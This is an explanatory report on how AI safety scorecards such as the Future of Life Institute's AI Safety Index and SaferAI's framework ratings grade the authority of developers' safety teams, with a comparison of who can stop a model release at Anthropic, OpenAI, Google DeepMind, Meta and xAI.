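# Safety Team Authority as an Indicator in Ratings of AI Developers

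## What is safety team authority, and why would a rating grade it?

Safety team authority is the formal power of an AI company's safety staff to decide, block or delay what the company does with its models, or to escalate disputes to someone more senior. Several outside organisations grade that power when they rate AI companies on safety. It is separate from the team's size and funding, so even a large team may have no say over a release.

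The companies in question are frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. Where these companies have safety teams, some staff test whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Others build filters that stop customers from using the model in these ways, or study its internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does.

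A safety team's authority starts to matter when testing is finished and the company has to choose between releasing the model on schedule and holding it back. Staff with revenue targets want to release it, and a competitor may have just launched its own model. If the safety staff think the safeguards are too weak, someone has to make the final decision. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how they assess severe risks and decide whether to proceed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, Anthropic writes that it intends its governance commitments to promote accountability inside and outside the company.

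A scorecard is a published rating that grades several developers on the same set of safety indicators. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence that the institute had sorted under 37 indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch is also a scorecard. Some of the many indicators in these scorecards concern power, meaning who decides, who can object, and who can overrule the objection.

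### Resources and authority

A safety team's resources are its people, money and computing power. Computing power counts as a resource because safety experiments need the same chips that the company wants for training its next model. Authority is the team's ability to make things happen or stop them, and it comes in four forms.

A deployment veto is the power to stop a model release. An override is the power of a more senior person to set that veto aside, and the veto is binding when the people who want the release cannot override it. An aircraft mechanic has something like a veto if no plane may leave until the mechanic has signed the logbook. If the operations manager can sign instead when a flight is running late, the mechanic is only giving advice.

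The reporting line is the chain of managers or bodies to which the head of safety answers. A factory inspector who answers to the production manager has to take all bad news to the person whose output it will cut, and who also sets the inspector's pay. An inspector who answers to the factory's owner can report problems more easily. Similarly, the head of safety at an AI company may answer to a product executive, to the chief executive, or to the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive.

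Some boards set up a safety committee, a group of directors who oversee safety decisions. Similarly, a few of a hospital's trustees might form a patient-safety panel that can demand infection figures and question surgeons about them. A safety committee's influence depends on whether it can reverse decisions or only hears about them afterwards.

The last form is a protected budget, meaning money, staff posts or computing power that product managers cannot take away. For example, a town protects its fire brigade's budget by funding it from a separate levy that the council may not spend on roads. The money is a resource, but the rule that stops others from taking it is a form of authority. A budget of any size can have or lack such a rule.

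Each of these forms of authority can exist without the others, but may then have little effect. A safety head who has a formal veto but reports to the head of product may hesitate to use it. A board committee with full powers under the company's bylaws still depends on someone to run the tests and tell it the results.

### What different indicators can show

An input indicator measures what a company puts into safety, such as the number of researchers or the share of computing power. It gives some idea of how much testing is possible, since five people can't thoroughly examine a model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks in two weeks, but it doesn't show whether anyone acts on what the researchers find. Inputs are also hard to define. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about their technical safety teams, it asked them to separate immediate product safety, such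 as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), from longer-term research, and to count each person only once. Without such rules, a company could inflate its safety headcount by relabelling content-moderation engineers as safety staff.

A structural indicator grades how a company is organised. It can show who is supposed to decide before anything has gone wrong, but practice may differ. Stelling and colleagues point out that, under their own method, a company with sound internal habits and thin documents will score too low, while one with fine documents and poor follow-through will score too high. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Their criteria also cover whether a process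 exists, not how good it is. For example, a company may promise an outside audit and then pick an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

Outcome indicators measure what the models did. The Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain covers scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the robustness of safeguards under attack, and the record of public incidents. These indicators come closest to measuring what everybody cares about, but the evidence arrives late, and there is least of it for the most serious harms. Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little room to learn from accidents as airlines did. A developer may have avoided catastrophe because its safety team is excellent, because its model is too weak to cause one, or because it was lucky. For milder harms that have occurred,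 the institute itself warns that benchmark results are a floor and probably understate the damage.

Many indicators fall between these types. The institute's Risk Assessment domain, for instance, covers tests that companies have carried out, which go beyond organisational arrangements but are not real-world results. The three types are still useful for reading a scorecard because, depending on the type, a high mark means that the company has spent resources, put an arrangement in place, or achieved a result.

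### Why raters look at structure

The plainest reason to grade a safety team's authority is that raters can see it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the institute's grades as resting largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and developers disclose their rules far more readily than their staff numbers. Of the nine companies in the index, five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published safety frameworks. Only Z.ai told the institute how many technical safety staff it employs. It answered "10+" and described a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no number, and four companies did not return the survey.

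Figures on computing power are about as rare. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A rater cannot rank nine developers with one company's estimate for a single week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how it allocates computing power, arguing that the world cannot currently see inside AI labs.

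Lawmakers have widened the gap by asking for documents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the AI Office. Stelling and colleagues cite both requirements as reasons to study the frameworks closely. They also found that most of the frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, so a governance document may not show who holds authority.

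The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed on 29 September 2026, shows the same preference for structure. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the signatories have since agreed to form the internal team by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee by 31 January 2027. Neither Mascellino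 nor Stan mentions a minimum staff or budget, so a company could apparently meet the December deadline with a team of any size. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, also don't include an explicit power to stop a release.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it chose its indicators partly for convenience. It designed them around what companies disclose, and it leaves out spending on cybersecurity, for example, because companies rarely reveal it. Convenience is a weak reason to grade a company's structure, but there is a stronger one. Banks, nuclear plants and airlines have long used risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, and Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight in such industries helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. If that carries over to AI, a rater can learn something from the organisation chart about how a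 company will behave when safety becomes expensive, which the rater couldn't learn from a headcount taken in a year without that pressure.

### Five people with a veto, or two hundred without

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, are each about to release an equally capable model. Alder has five safety staff, and their head holds a binding veto that nobody who wants the release can override, including the chief executive. Birch's two hundred safety staff have no veto. They write a recommendation, and the chief executive decides whether to release the model.

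Suppose the model will, after much coaxing, guide a novice through a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. Birch's safety team of two hundred will probably discover this, because it has biologists, people skilled at drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and time to repeat the test. But a chief executive who has promised investors a launch decides whether the discovery changes anything. Alder's team of five can veto a release, but it may never find the problem, and it would use the veto only if it knew or suspected that the model was dangerous.

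Suppose instead that the flaw is obvious enough to turn up on the first afternoon of testing. Alder stops the release. Birch's extra 195 people add almost nothing, since everyone can already see the problem, and the launch still goes ahead if the chief executive insists. Which company is safer therefore depends on how well hidden the danger is and how well Birch's chief executive listens. A rater who counts staff will rank Birch first regardless, while one who considers only who can block a release will rank Alder first.

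The main question about these ratings is whether authority can substitute for resources. Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of adding the other. For example, an electric heater hardly helps in a room where a gas heater is already running. Inputs are complements if having more of one raises the value of adding the other, like a fishing rod and bait.

A veto can arguably substitute for safety staff. If Alder's head of safety can refuse every release until the product side has shown the model to be safe, the engineers who want the launch must do the testing, and five people might be enough to check their work. But the engineers would then choose the tests, and five overstretched reviewers may not recognise a weak one. Staff could also substitute for a veto. At Birch, safety staff who sit with the engineers for months might fix most problems long before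 release, so a veto would rarely be used.

The argument for complements is simpler. A finding is more useful where somebody can act on it, and a veto is more useful when the person holding it is well informed. A test would compare the effect of fifty new testers at Alder with their effect at a company just like Alder but without the veto. Comparing Alder with Birch wouldn't work, because fifty more people matter less to a team of two hundred, with or without a veto. The two inputs may also be neither substitutes nor complements, with each adding the same amount whatever the level of the other. Or the relationship may change with scale, so that the first twenty testers might make a veto far more useful and the next two hundred might make it nearly redundant.

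The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on whether safeguards are sufficient for release, and that xAI "build a substantial safety team". Reviewers who think authority and resources are complements would be expected to give this advice, since it directs each company to what it lacks, but reviewers who think the two simply add up might give the same advice. It is harder to keep the scoring neutral between these views. A rater who averages a high mark for authority with a low mark for staffing will give Alder and Birch similar scores, even if every reviewer on the panel believes that a veto is useless without testers.

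## Which scorecards grade safety authority, and with which indicators?

Two organisations grade safety authority in enough detail to show what earns a good mark. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside reviewers give each company letter grades for broad areas of safety. SaferAI uses Stelling and colleagues' method to give percentage marks to individual commitments in a company's safety framework. Neither has an indicator called "authority". The relevant indicators are spread across several headings, and one of the headings that sounds most relevant mostly covers something else.

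### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: ten for Information Sharing, nine for Current Harms, six for Risk Assessment, and four each for Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and on military use.

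The institute collected evidence from public documents and a 35-question company survey, and sorted it into grading sheets. On 3 June 2026 it sent these to seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The reviewers graded the nine companies from A+ to F, but only in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall grade. It used the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ counts as 4.3 and an F as 0.

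The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. One reviewer may base a Safety Frameworks grade mostly on who can stop a release, while another may care more about how precisely the company defines dangerous capabilities. If a reviewer weighed that domain's four indicators equally, Risk Governance, which covers authority, would make up a quarter of the domain grade and a twenty-fourth, or about 4%, of the overall grade. The actual share could be much higher or close to zero, and outsiders can't work it out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

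Under Risk Governance, reviewers consider whether a company's risks have clear owners and independent oversight, and whether the company has enough layers of review to catch one person's mistake. The grading sheet has six rows: decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture, and transparency. Most of the evidence on authority is in the rows on decision-making (who approves a release), advice and challenge (risk officers and advisory groups), and oversight (the board and its committees). For OpenAI, for example, these rows cover an advisory group that makes recommendations, executives who may reject them, and a board committee that may reverse the executives' decision.

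The reviewers had this kind of information only for the five companies with published safety frameworks. For the other four, the sheet contains mostly general pledges, such as one to put a named leader in charge of AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute prints matching passages from the European code of practice and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois beside the company entries. Companies that sign the code agree to assign a board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee how they manage the gravest risks, and to give the people responsible for those risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. Reviewers may use these passages as a reference, but the institute does not make them the standard for a grade.

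The grading scale is vaguer. An A in Safety Frameworks requires "strong accountability", a C fits a framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F means the company has no credible framework. None of the five descriptions mentions vetoes, overrides or reporting lines. Several reviewers still criticised the published frameworks for weak binding authority, and the institute's key findings include a complaint that some frameworks lack clear decision authority.

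The Governance and Accountability domain has less to do with safety authority than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company makes public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The institute judges a policy's quality by scoring each of 29 items from 0 to 10.

Whistleblowing is a kind of escalation, since it lets an employee take a concern past a manager who won't listen. A couple of the 29 points resemble a reporting line. Companies earn credit for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, for example to the board's audit committee, and for an independent person who receives reports and preferably answers to the board. But these channels are mainly for violations and serious dangers. A head of safety who thinks a model needs two more weeks of testing probably has no violation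 to report, and even an excellent whistleblowing policy wouldn't give them the authority to delay the release.

The fourth indicator, Company Structure and Mandate, covers the level above management. Reviewers judge whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. The evidence describes the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and xAI's decision to stop being a benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit). The entries for the other six companies are little more than "For-profit company".

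This indicator adds something that Risk Governance could miss, because a board committee is unlikely to be more independent than the people who appoint its members. However, it is only loosely connected to any particular release, because trustees who choose directors can change the board over several years but have no say over next week's launch unless another rule gives them one.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

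The institute took the structure of its Safety Frameworks domain and some of the evidence from SaferAI, but the institute's reviewers did all the grading. The two scorecards therefore use much the same indicators of authority. If both rate a company's governance poorly, that is weaker confirmation than poor ratings from two separately designed studies.

Stelling and colleagues derived their 65 criteria from work by Siméon Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from other high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The researchers applied them to the twelve companies that had published frameworks as promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Only five of these are also in the AI Safety Index.

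Each criterion has seven possible scores, from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely does, and 25% if it gives limited information. It gets 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for excellent commitments, and 100% for exemplary ones. Firm commitments score higher, so a company that says it "will" consult its board does better than one that says it "may".

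One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues also published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a reader who disagrees with a score for authority can look up the quotation behind it. This is impossible with the index.

A one-page table from the Future of Life Institute gives the weights within governance. Decision-making counts for 25%, advice and challenge, audit, and oversight for 20% each, culture for 10%, and transparency for 5%. Ten of the twenty governance criteria deal with who decides, who advises and who oversees. A board risk committee, for example, counts for 2.5% of a company's total score, because it is half of oversight, oversight is 20% of governance, and governance is 25% of the total. Each criterion's share can be calculated the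 same way, by multiplying the weights.

| Criterion | What earns credit | Share of total score | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 Management risk committee | A specific executive body makes decisions about risk | 1.6% | 0% | 90% |
| 4.1.3 Go/no-go protocol | The company explains how, and on what basis, it decides on development and release | 1.6% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 4.2.1 Executive risk officer | A senior manager oversees the risk process, does not own the risks, and has enough staff | 0.8% | 0% | 75% |
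| 4.2.2 Advisory committee | A body with risk expertise meets regularly and advises management | 0.8% | 5% | 90% |
| 4.2.3 Risk tracking | The company monitors its risk levels over time | 0.8% | 25% | 75% |
| 4.2.4 Challenge | People with risk expertise can challenge management's decisions | 0.8% | 10% | 50% |
| 4.2.5 Risk reporting | Senior management and the board regularly receive information about risk | 0.8% | 25% | 75% |
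| 4.2.6 Central risk function | One team coordinates all risk management | 0.8% | 0% | 50% |
| 4.4.1 Board risk committee | A committee of directors oversees decisions about risk | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| 4.4.2 Other oversight body | A trust, council or similar body outside the board oversees decisions | 2.5% | 0% | 75% |

Together the ten criteria account for about 13% of the total score. On six of them, at least half of the twelve companies scored zero. The go/no-go protocol is the clear exception, with a median of 62.5%, because SaferAI gives credit for a clear account of how the company decides, whoever makes the decision. A company could therefore score well even if its chief executive has the final say and its safety staff cannot stop a release. Six companies earned 75%, even though Stelling and colleagues found that final authority typically rests with executives.

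The definition of an executive risk officer also leaves little room for a veto. To stay independent, the officer should make sure that the risk process works without owning the risks. Banks similarly have a lending department that takes risks and a separate risk department that questions them. A safety head who has to approve every release doesn't fit neatly into either role. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases, but couldn't tell whether the role belonged with the people who make decisions or with those who challenge them.

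Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both publish accurate frameworks. Alder's head of safety has a veto that nobody can override, while Birch's safety staff advise a chief executive who is free to ignore them. Each developer could earn a high mark for its go/no-go protocol. None of the ten criteria gives extra credit for a binding veto, but Birch could earn credit for an advisory committee if some of its safety staff met regularly as a formal body. Birch might therefore get a higher score for authority than Alder.

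### What the scores look like

The overall grade in the AI Safety Index has a maximum of 4.3. A dash means that the scorecard does not cover the company.

| Company | Index: overall | Index: Safety Frameworks | Index: Governance and Accountability | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 33% | 35% |
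| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 16% | 16% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | – | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | – | – |
| G42 | – | – | – | 24% | 38% |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | – | – | – | 18% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | – | – | – | 16% | 23% |
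| Magic | – | – | – | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | – | – | – | 10% | 17% |
| Cohere | – | – | – | 8% | 7% |

Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second on both scorecards. Google DeepMind ranks third in the index but has the lowest SaferAI governance score of the five companies that both cover. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own narrow focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks, since other raters also consider things like published safety research. None of the columns is a grade for authority alone, as even SaferAI's governance score includes audit, culture and transparency.

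The median SaferAI score is 18% overall and 20% for governance. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get under the normal weights if it matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. The ceiling is 51% overall and 75% for governance, although the paper's appendix gives slightly different totals, including 78% for governance.

Governance has the largest gap between median and ceiling of the four dimensions, at 55 points. In risk analysis and evaluation, the median is 17% and the ceiling is 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that nobody may yet have good methods for setting and measuring an acceptable level of AI risk, whereas boards and risk officers have a long history in other industries. If so, most developers score badly on governance because they haven't adopted arrangements that already exist. The median score for having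 an executive risk officer is 0%, which fits this explanation.

However, the ceiling combines the best parts of several companies' frameworks, and nobody has shown that those parts would work together. Companies further from the frontier may also find it easier to make ambitious promises. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, has the only high score for a management risk committee, at 90%, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Without G42, the best score on that criterion would be 25%, which alone would lower the governance ceiling by about four points.

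The marks also depend on when SaferAI read a framework. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, released in July 2025, which also had 65 criteria. Google DeepMind gets 90% for an advisory committee in the Future of Life Institute table, which has scores from that month, but 10% in the later assessment by Stelling and colleagues. Between the two assessments, the company removed the names of three internal councils from its framework and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function", though the councils may have continued to meet as before.

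SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its current scores may differ from those in the table. The scores in the table are already out of date for some companies. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The policy was at version 3.2 when the institute's reviewers did their grading, and Meta and Google DeepMind had issued new frameworks in April 2026. The two scorecards are therefore based partly on different documents, and a company's position may differ between them for that reason alone.

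### Other ratings and proposals

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch has also scored real companies, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% overall, according to Stelling and colleagues. It covers many safety practices beyond the frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute uses its list of published safety research in the Existential Safety domain. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued their 2026 frameworks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions that UC Berkeley also evaluated the risk management of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in April 2026.

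Other schemes exist only as proposals. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published a rubric for grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. In another 2024 paper, Titus proposed nine broad criteria, including clarity and robustness. Stelling and colleagues note that neither paper applied its criteria to companies, and they present their own study as filling that gap. They also argue that broad criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them. The UK AI Safety Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have compared the contents of frameworks without scoring them.

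### Which forms of authority the scorecards cover

The comparison below covers only the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, because neither the Future of Life Institute nor Stelling and colleagues discuss how AI Lab Watch or the two proposed sets of criteria treat safety authority. "Graded" means the raters look directly for that form of authority, even if they don't give it a separate mark. "Partly graded" means they look for something close to it.

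A board safety committee is the only one of the four forms that both scorecards grade directly. The index comes close to grading vetoes directly, because its reviewers can see who approves a release and who may overrule the safety staff, but they are not instructed to reward a binding veto. Reporting lines are harder to find in either scorecard. SaferAI gives credit when the board regularly receives information about risk, but a head of safety could send the board monthly reports and still answer to the head of product.

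Neither scorecard has an indicator for whether a safety team's budget and computing power are protected from cuts. SaferAI requires an executive risk officer to have sufficient resources, and the index refers reviewers to a similar provision in the European code. But a team with enough computing power in March may still lose half of it in April.

| Form of authority | AI Safety Index | SaferAI ratings |
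|---|---|---|
| Deployment veto | Partly graded: reviewers see who approves releases and who may overrule safety advice | Partly graded: credit for a clear decision process, whoever has the final say |
| Reporting line | Partly graded: reviewers see some roles and lines of supervision | Partly graded: credit for an independent risk officer and for regular reports to the board |
| Board safety committee | Graded: part of Risk Governance, with no separate mark | Graded: a criterion of its own, worth 2.5% of the total |
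| Protected budget | Not graded | Not graded: credit only for sufficient resources |

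## Who can stop a model release at each developer?

None of the five AI Safety Index companies with a published safety framework clearly gives its safety staff a veto that executives cannot override. Anthropic comes closest, because its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, approves release decisions together with the chief executive. At OpenAI, a safety group advises the executives, who make the decision. Meta leaves the decision to a senior executive or a director under that executive, Google DeepMind leaves it to an unnamed body, and xAI doesn't assign it to anybody.

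### Five grades of stopping power

A safety team's rights over a release may range from commenting on it to forbidding it. The table lists these rights from weakest to strongest. The last column matters most to outside readers, who have only the company's document to rely on.

| Grade | What the safety function can do | What the document must state |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend for or against a release | Who gives the advice, and that the decision-maker receives it before deciding |
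| Delay pending review | Hold a release until a review ends | Who can start the review, that the release waits for it, and what ends it |
| Veto that leaders can override | Refuse a release unless an executive overrules the refusal | That the release needs the safety function's approval, and which executives can proceed without it |
| Veto that only the board can override | Refuse a release unless the directors overrule the refusal | That the release needs this approval, and that executives must get a board decision to proceed without it |
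| Binding veto | Refuse a release, with no appeal to anyone who wants it | That nobody can proceed without this approval, and that executives cannot escape a refusal by replacing the officer or changing the rule |

A determined chief executive can launch a model against a safety team's advice or its overridable veto, but the two have different effects if the chief executive does nothing. A veto holds up the launch until a particular executive overrules it, and everyone then knows who did so. If the team can only advise, the launch may go ahead without anyone answering its objection.

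A safety team that can delay a release until it is satisfied has, in effect, a veto, but a team that can delay it only for a fixed period, such as three days, has little more than an advisory role. A veto that only the board can override binds executives, but it may not hold if the directors want the release as much as the executives do.

Companies often don't say what happens when the safety officer refuses to approve a release and the chief executive wants to go ahead, though that would settle the grade. Some developers further from the frontier are a little clearer. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company, under which the board or its risk management committee makes final decisions. G42's governance board consists of the company's general counsel, its head of technology risk and two executives whose titles cover responsible AI, so nobody on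 it has a product title. NVIDIA writes that its risk teams have the authority to intervene, but doesn't spell out their roles.

### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic makes its main safety decisions through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of the company's models, the protections in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

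The company's experts assess the risks and draft the report. They then ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting release or development plans. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which helps choose the directors.

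The procedure changes if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on what it calls a marginal risk analysis, which argues that its own models add relatively little danger given the dangers that other developers' models already pose. In that case, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Suppose a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent. If Anthropic argues that its filters reliably block such requests, the chief executive and the RSO can approve the report by themselves. If it admits that the filters sometimes fail but argues that a rival's model already gives the same help, they also need approval from the board and the trust.

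On a plain reading, the RSO can block a release, because approval requires both the RSO and the chief executive. The policy also lists approving relevant development and deployment decisions among the RSO's duties. It doesn't cover a disagreement between the two. The Future of Life Institute, summarising version 3.2, wrote that the chief executive alone makes the final decision. Version 3.4 names both people, and Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this step between those versions. On the plain reading, the chief executive cannot override the RSO's veto, at least while the same person remains RSO, but can if the institute is right about how the company works.

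Anthropic also doesn't specify who judges whether a comparison with competitors has played a "major role". The chief executive and the RSO receive the report first, so presumably they make that judgment, which means they would decide whether their own decision needs anyone else's approval.

Another gap arises because Anthropic does not write a new Risk Report for every model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it promises a separate analysis, but the policy sets out no procedure for approving that analysis. The RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions probably covers such a release. The board and the LTBT must approve Risk Reports, but there may not be a new one for that model.

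The July revision did not change the approval steps, but it reduced the number of people who can check the reasoning behind a decision. Anthropic used to promise the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted version, because it considers some details too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. An April change added scrutiny by giving the LTBT the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report (Anthropic, 2026). Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop a release.

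### OpenAI

OpenAI bases its rules on two levels of dangerous capability, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI considers harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

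OpenAI staff put their test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders. The SAG may recommend approving the release, testing the model further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leaders then accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the process and can reverse their decision.

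The SAG therefore has the power to advise, but it may not be guaranteed the chance to do so, since Stelling and colleagues quote a provision that lets the leadership make decisions without the SAG's participation. A delay pending review would require a rule that the release wait until the SAG has finished.

The framework does make it awkward to reject the SAG's advice. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If the SAG reports that the safeguards fall short, an executive who releases the model anyway has to argue that they are sufficient. That is harder than saying the launch is worth the risk, but the executive still judges what counts as sufficient.

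This procedure may soon change. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. It also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. A May 2026 document on how OpenAI meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026) leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

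Astra's rating makes leadership's power to override the SAG more important. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, but for a Critical model it also needs them during development. If leadership rejects the SAG's advice on a Critical model, it could expose the company's own systems to the model months before any customer uses it.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company updated to version 3.1 in April 2026, has a clear rule for releasing models but doesn't make clear who decides whether a model meets it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company releases a model externally only after the "appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical capability level, the company's term for a level that signals a risk of severe harm, this function must also have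 a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The governance function also reviews material updates to the safety case. The company also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems.

Google DeepMind's framework requires a governance function to approve a release, not just advise on it. If that function is a council of safety researchers whom no product manager can overrule, Google DeepMind has one of the strongest safety vetoes in the industry. But it could also be a committee of the executives who scheduled the launch, in which case there would be no safety veto.

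The company used to name three councils: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It listed them only as examples of bodies that might approve its response to a dangerous model, and did not explain which would prevail if they disagreed.

### Meta

Under version 2 of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, from April 2026, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to ask for more testing, require further protections, or approve a model for deployment. Before that decision, the relevant research or product teams review the assessment of remaining risk, and reviewers from other disciplines join them as needed.

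The director probably cannot release a model over the Chief AI Officer's objection, because Meta writes that deployment goes ahead with that officer's approval, although the word "or" could suggest that either person can approve a release alone. It is less clear whether the director can block a release that the officer wants. The officer supervises the director and oversees the entire process of evaluation and mitigation, and nothing in the institute's account of the framework prevents the officer from approving a model that the director has refused.

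The director can therefore only delay a release, and the Chief AI Officer can end the delay. This power is still useful, because the extra tests the director demands can reveal a problem that changes the officer's mind. But if the Chief AI Officer is also responsible for getting Meta's models to market, the same person has to weigh the launch against the risk, with a subordinate as the main internal check.

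### xAI

xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, relies on numbers more than people. The company sets thresholds on benchmarks, for example for questions about biology and chemistry, and uses them to decide whether to release a model and whether to limit some functions to trusted users. It does not explain who applies the thresholds or who decides when a result is disputed.

A numerical threshold could replace a veto if a bad score automatically stopped the release. xAI rules this out by saying that the expected benefits of a deployment may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The company doesn't name the person who weighs the two. It makes risk owners responsible for reducing particular risks but does not give them the power to refuse a release.

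| Developer | Who decides | Power of the safety function | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and RSO, plus the board and LTBT in some cases | Veto, with no override stated | What happens if the chief executive and RSO disagree |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Advice | Whether the rewritten framework will keep the override |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function" | Unknown | Which body this is and who sits on it |
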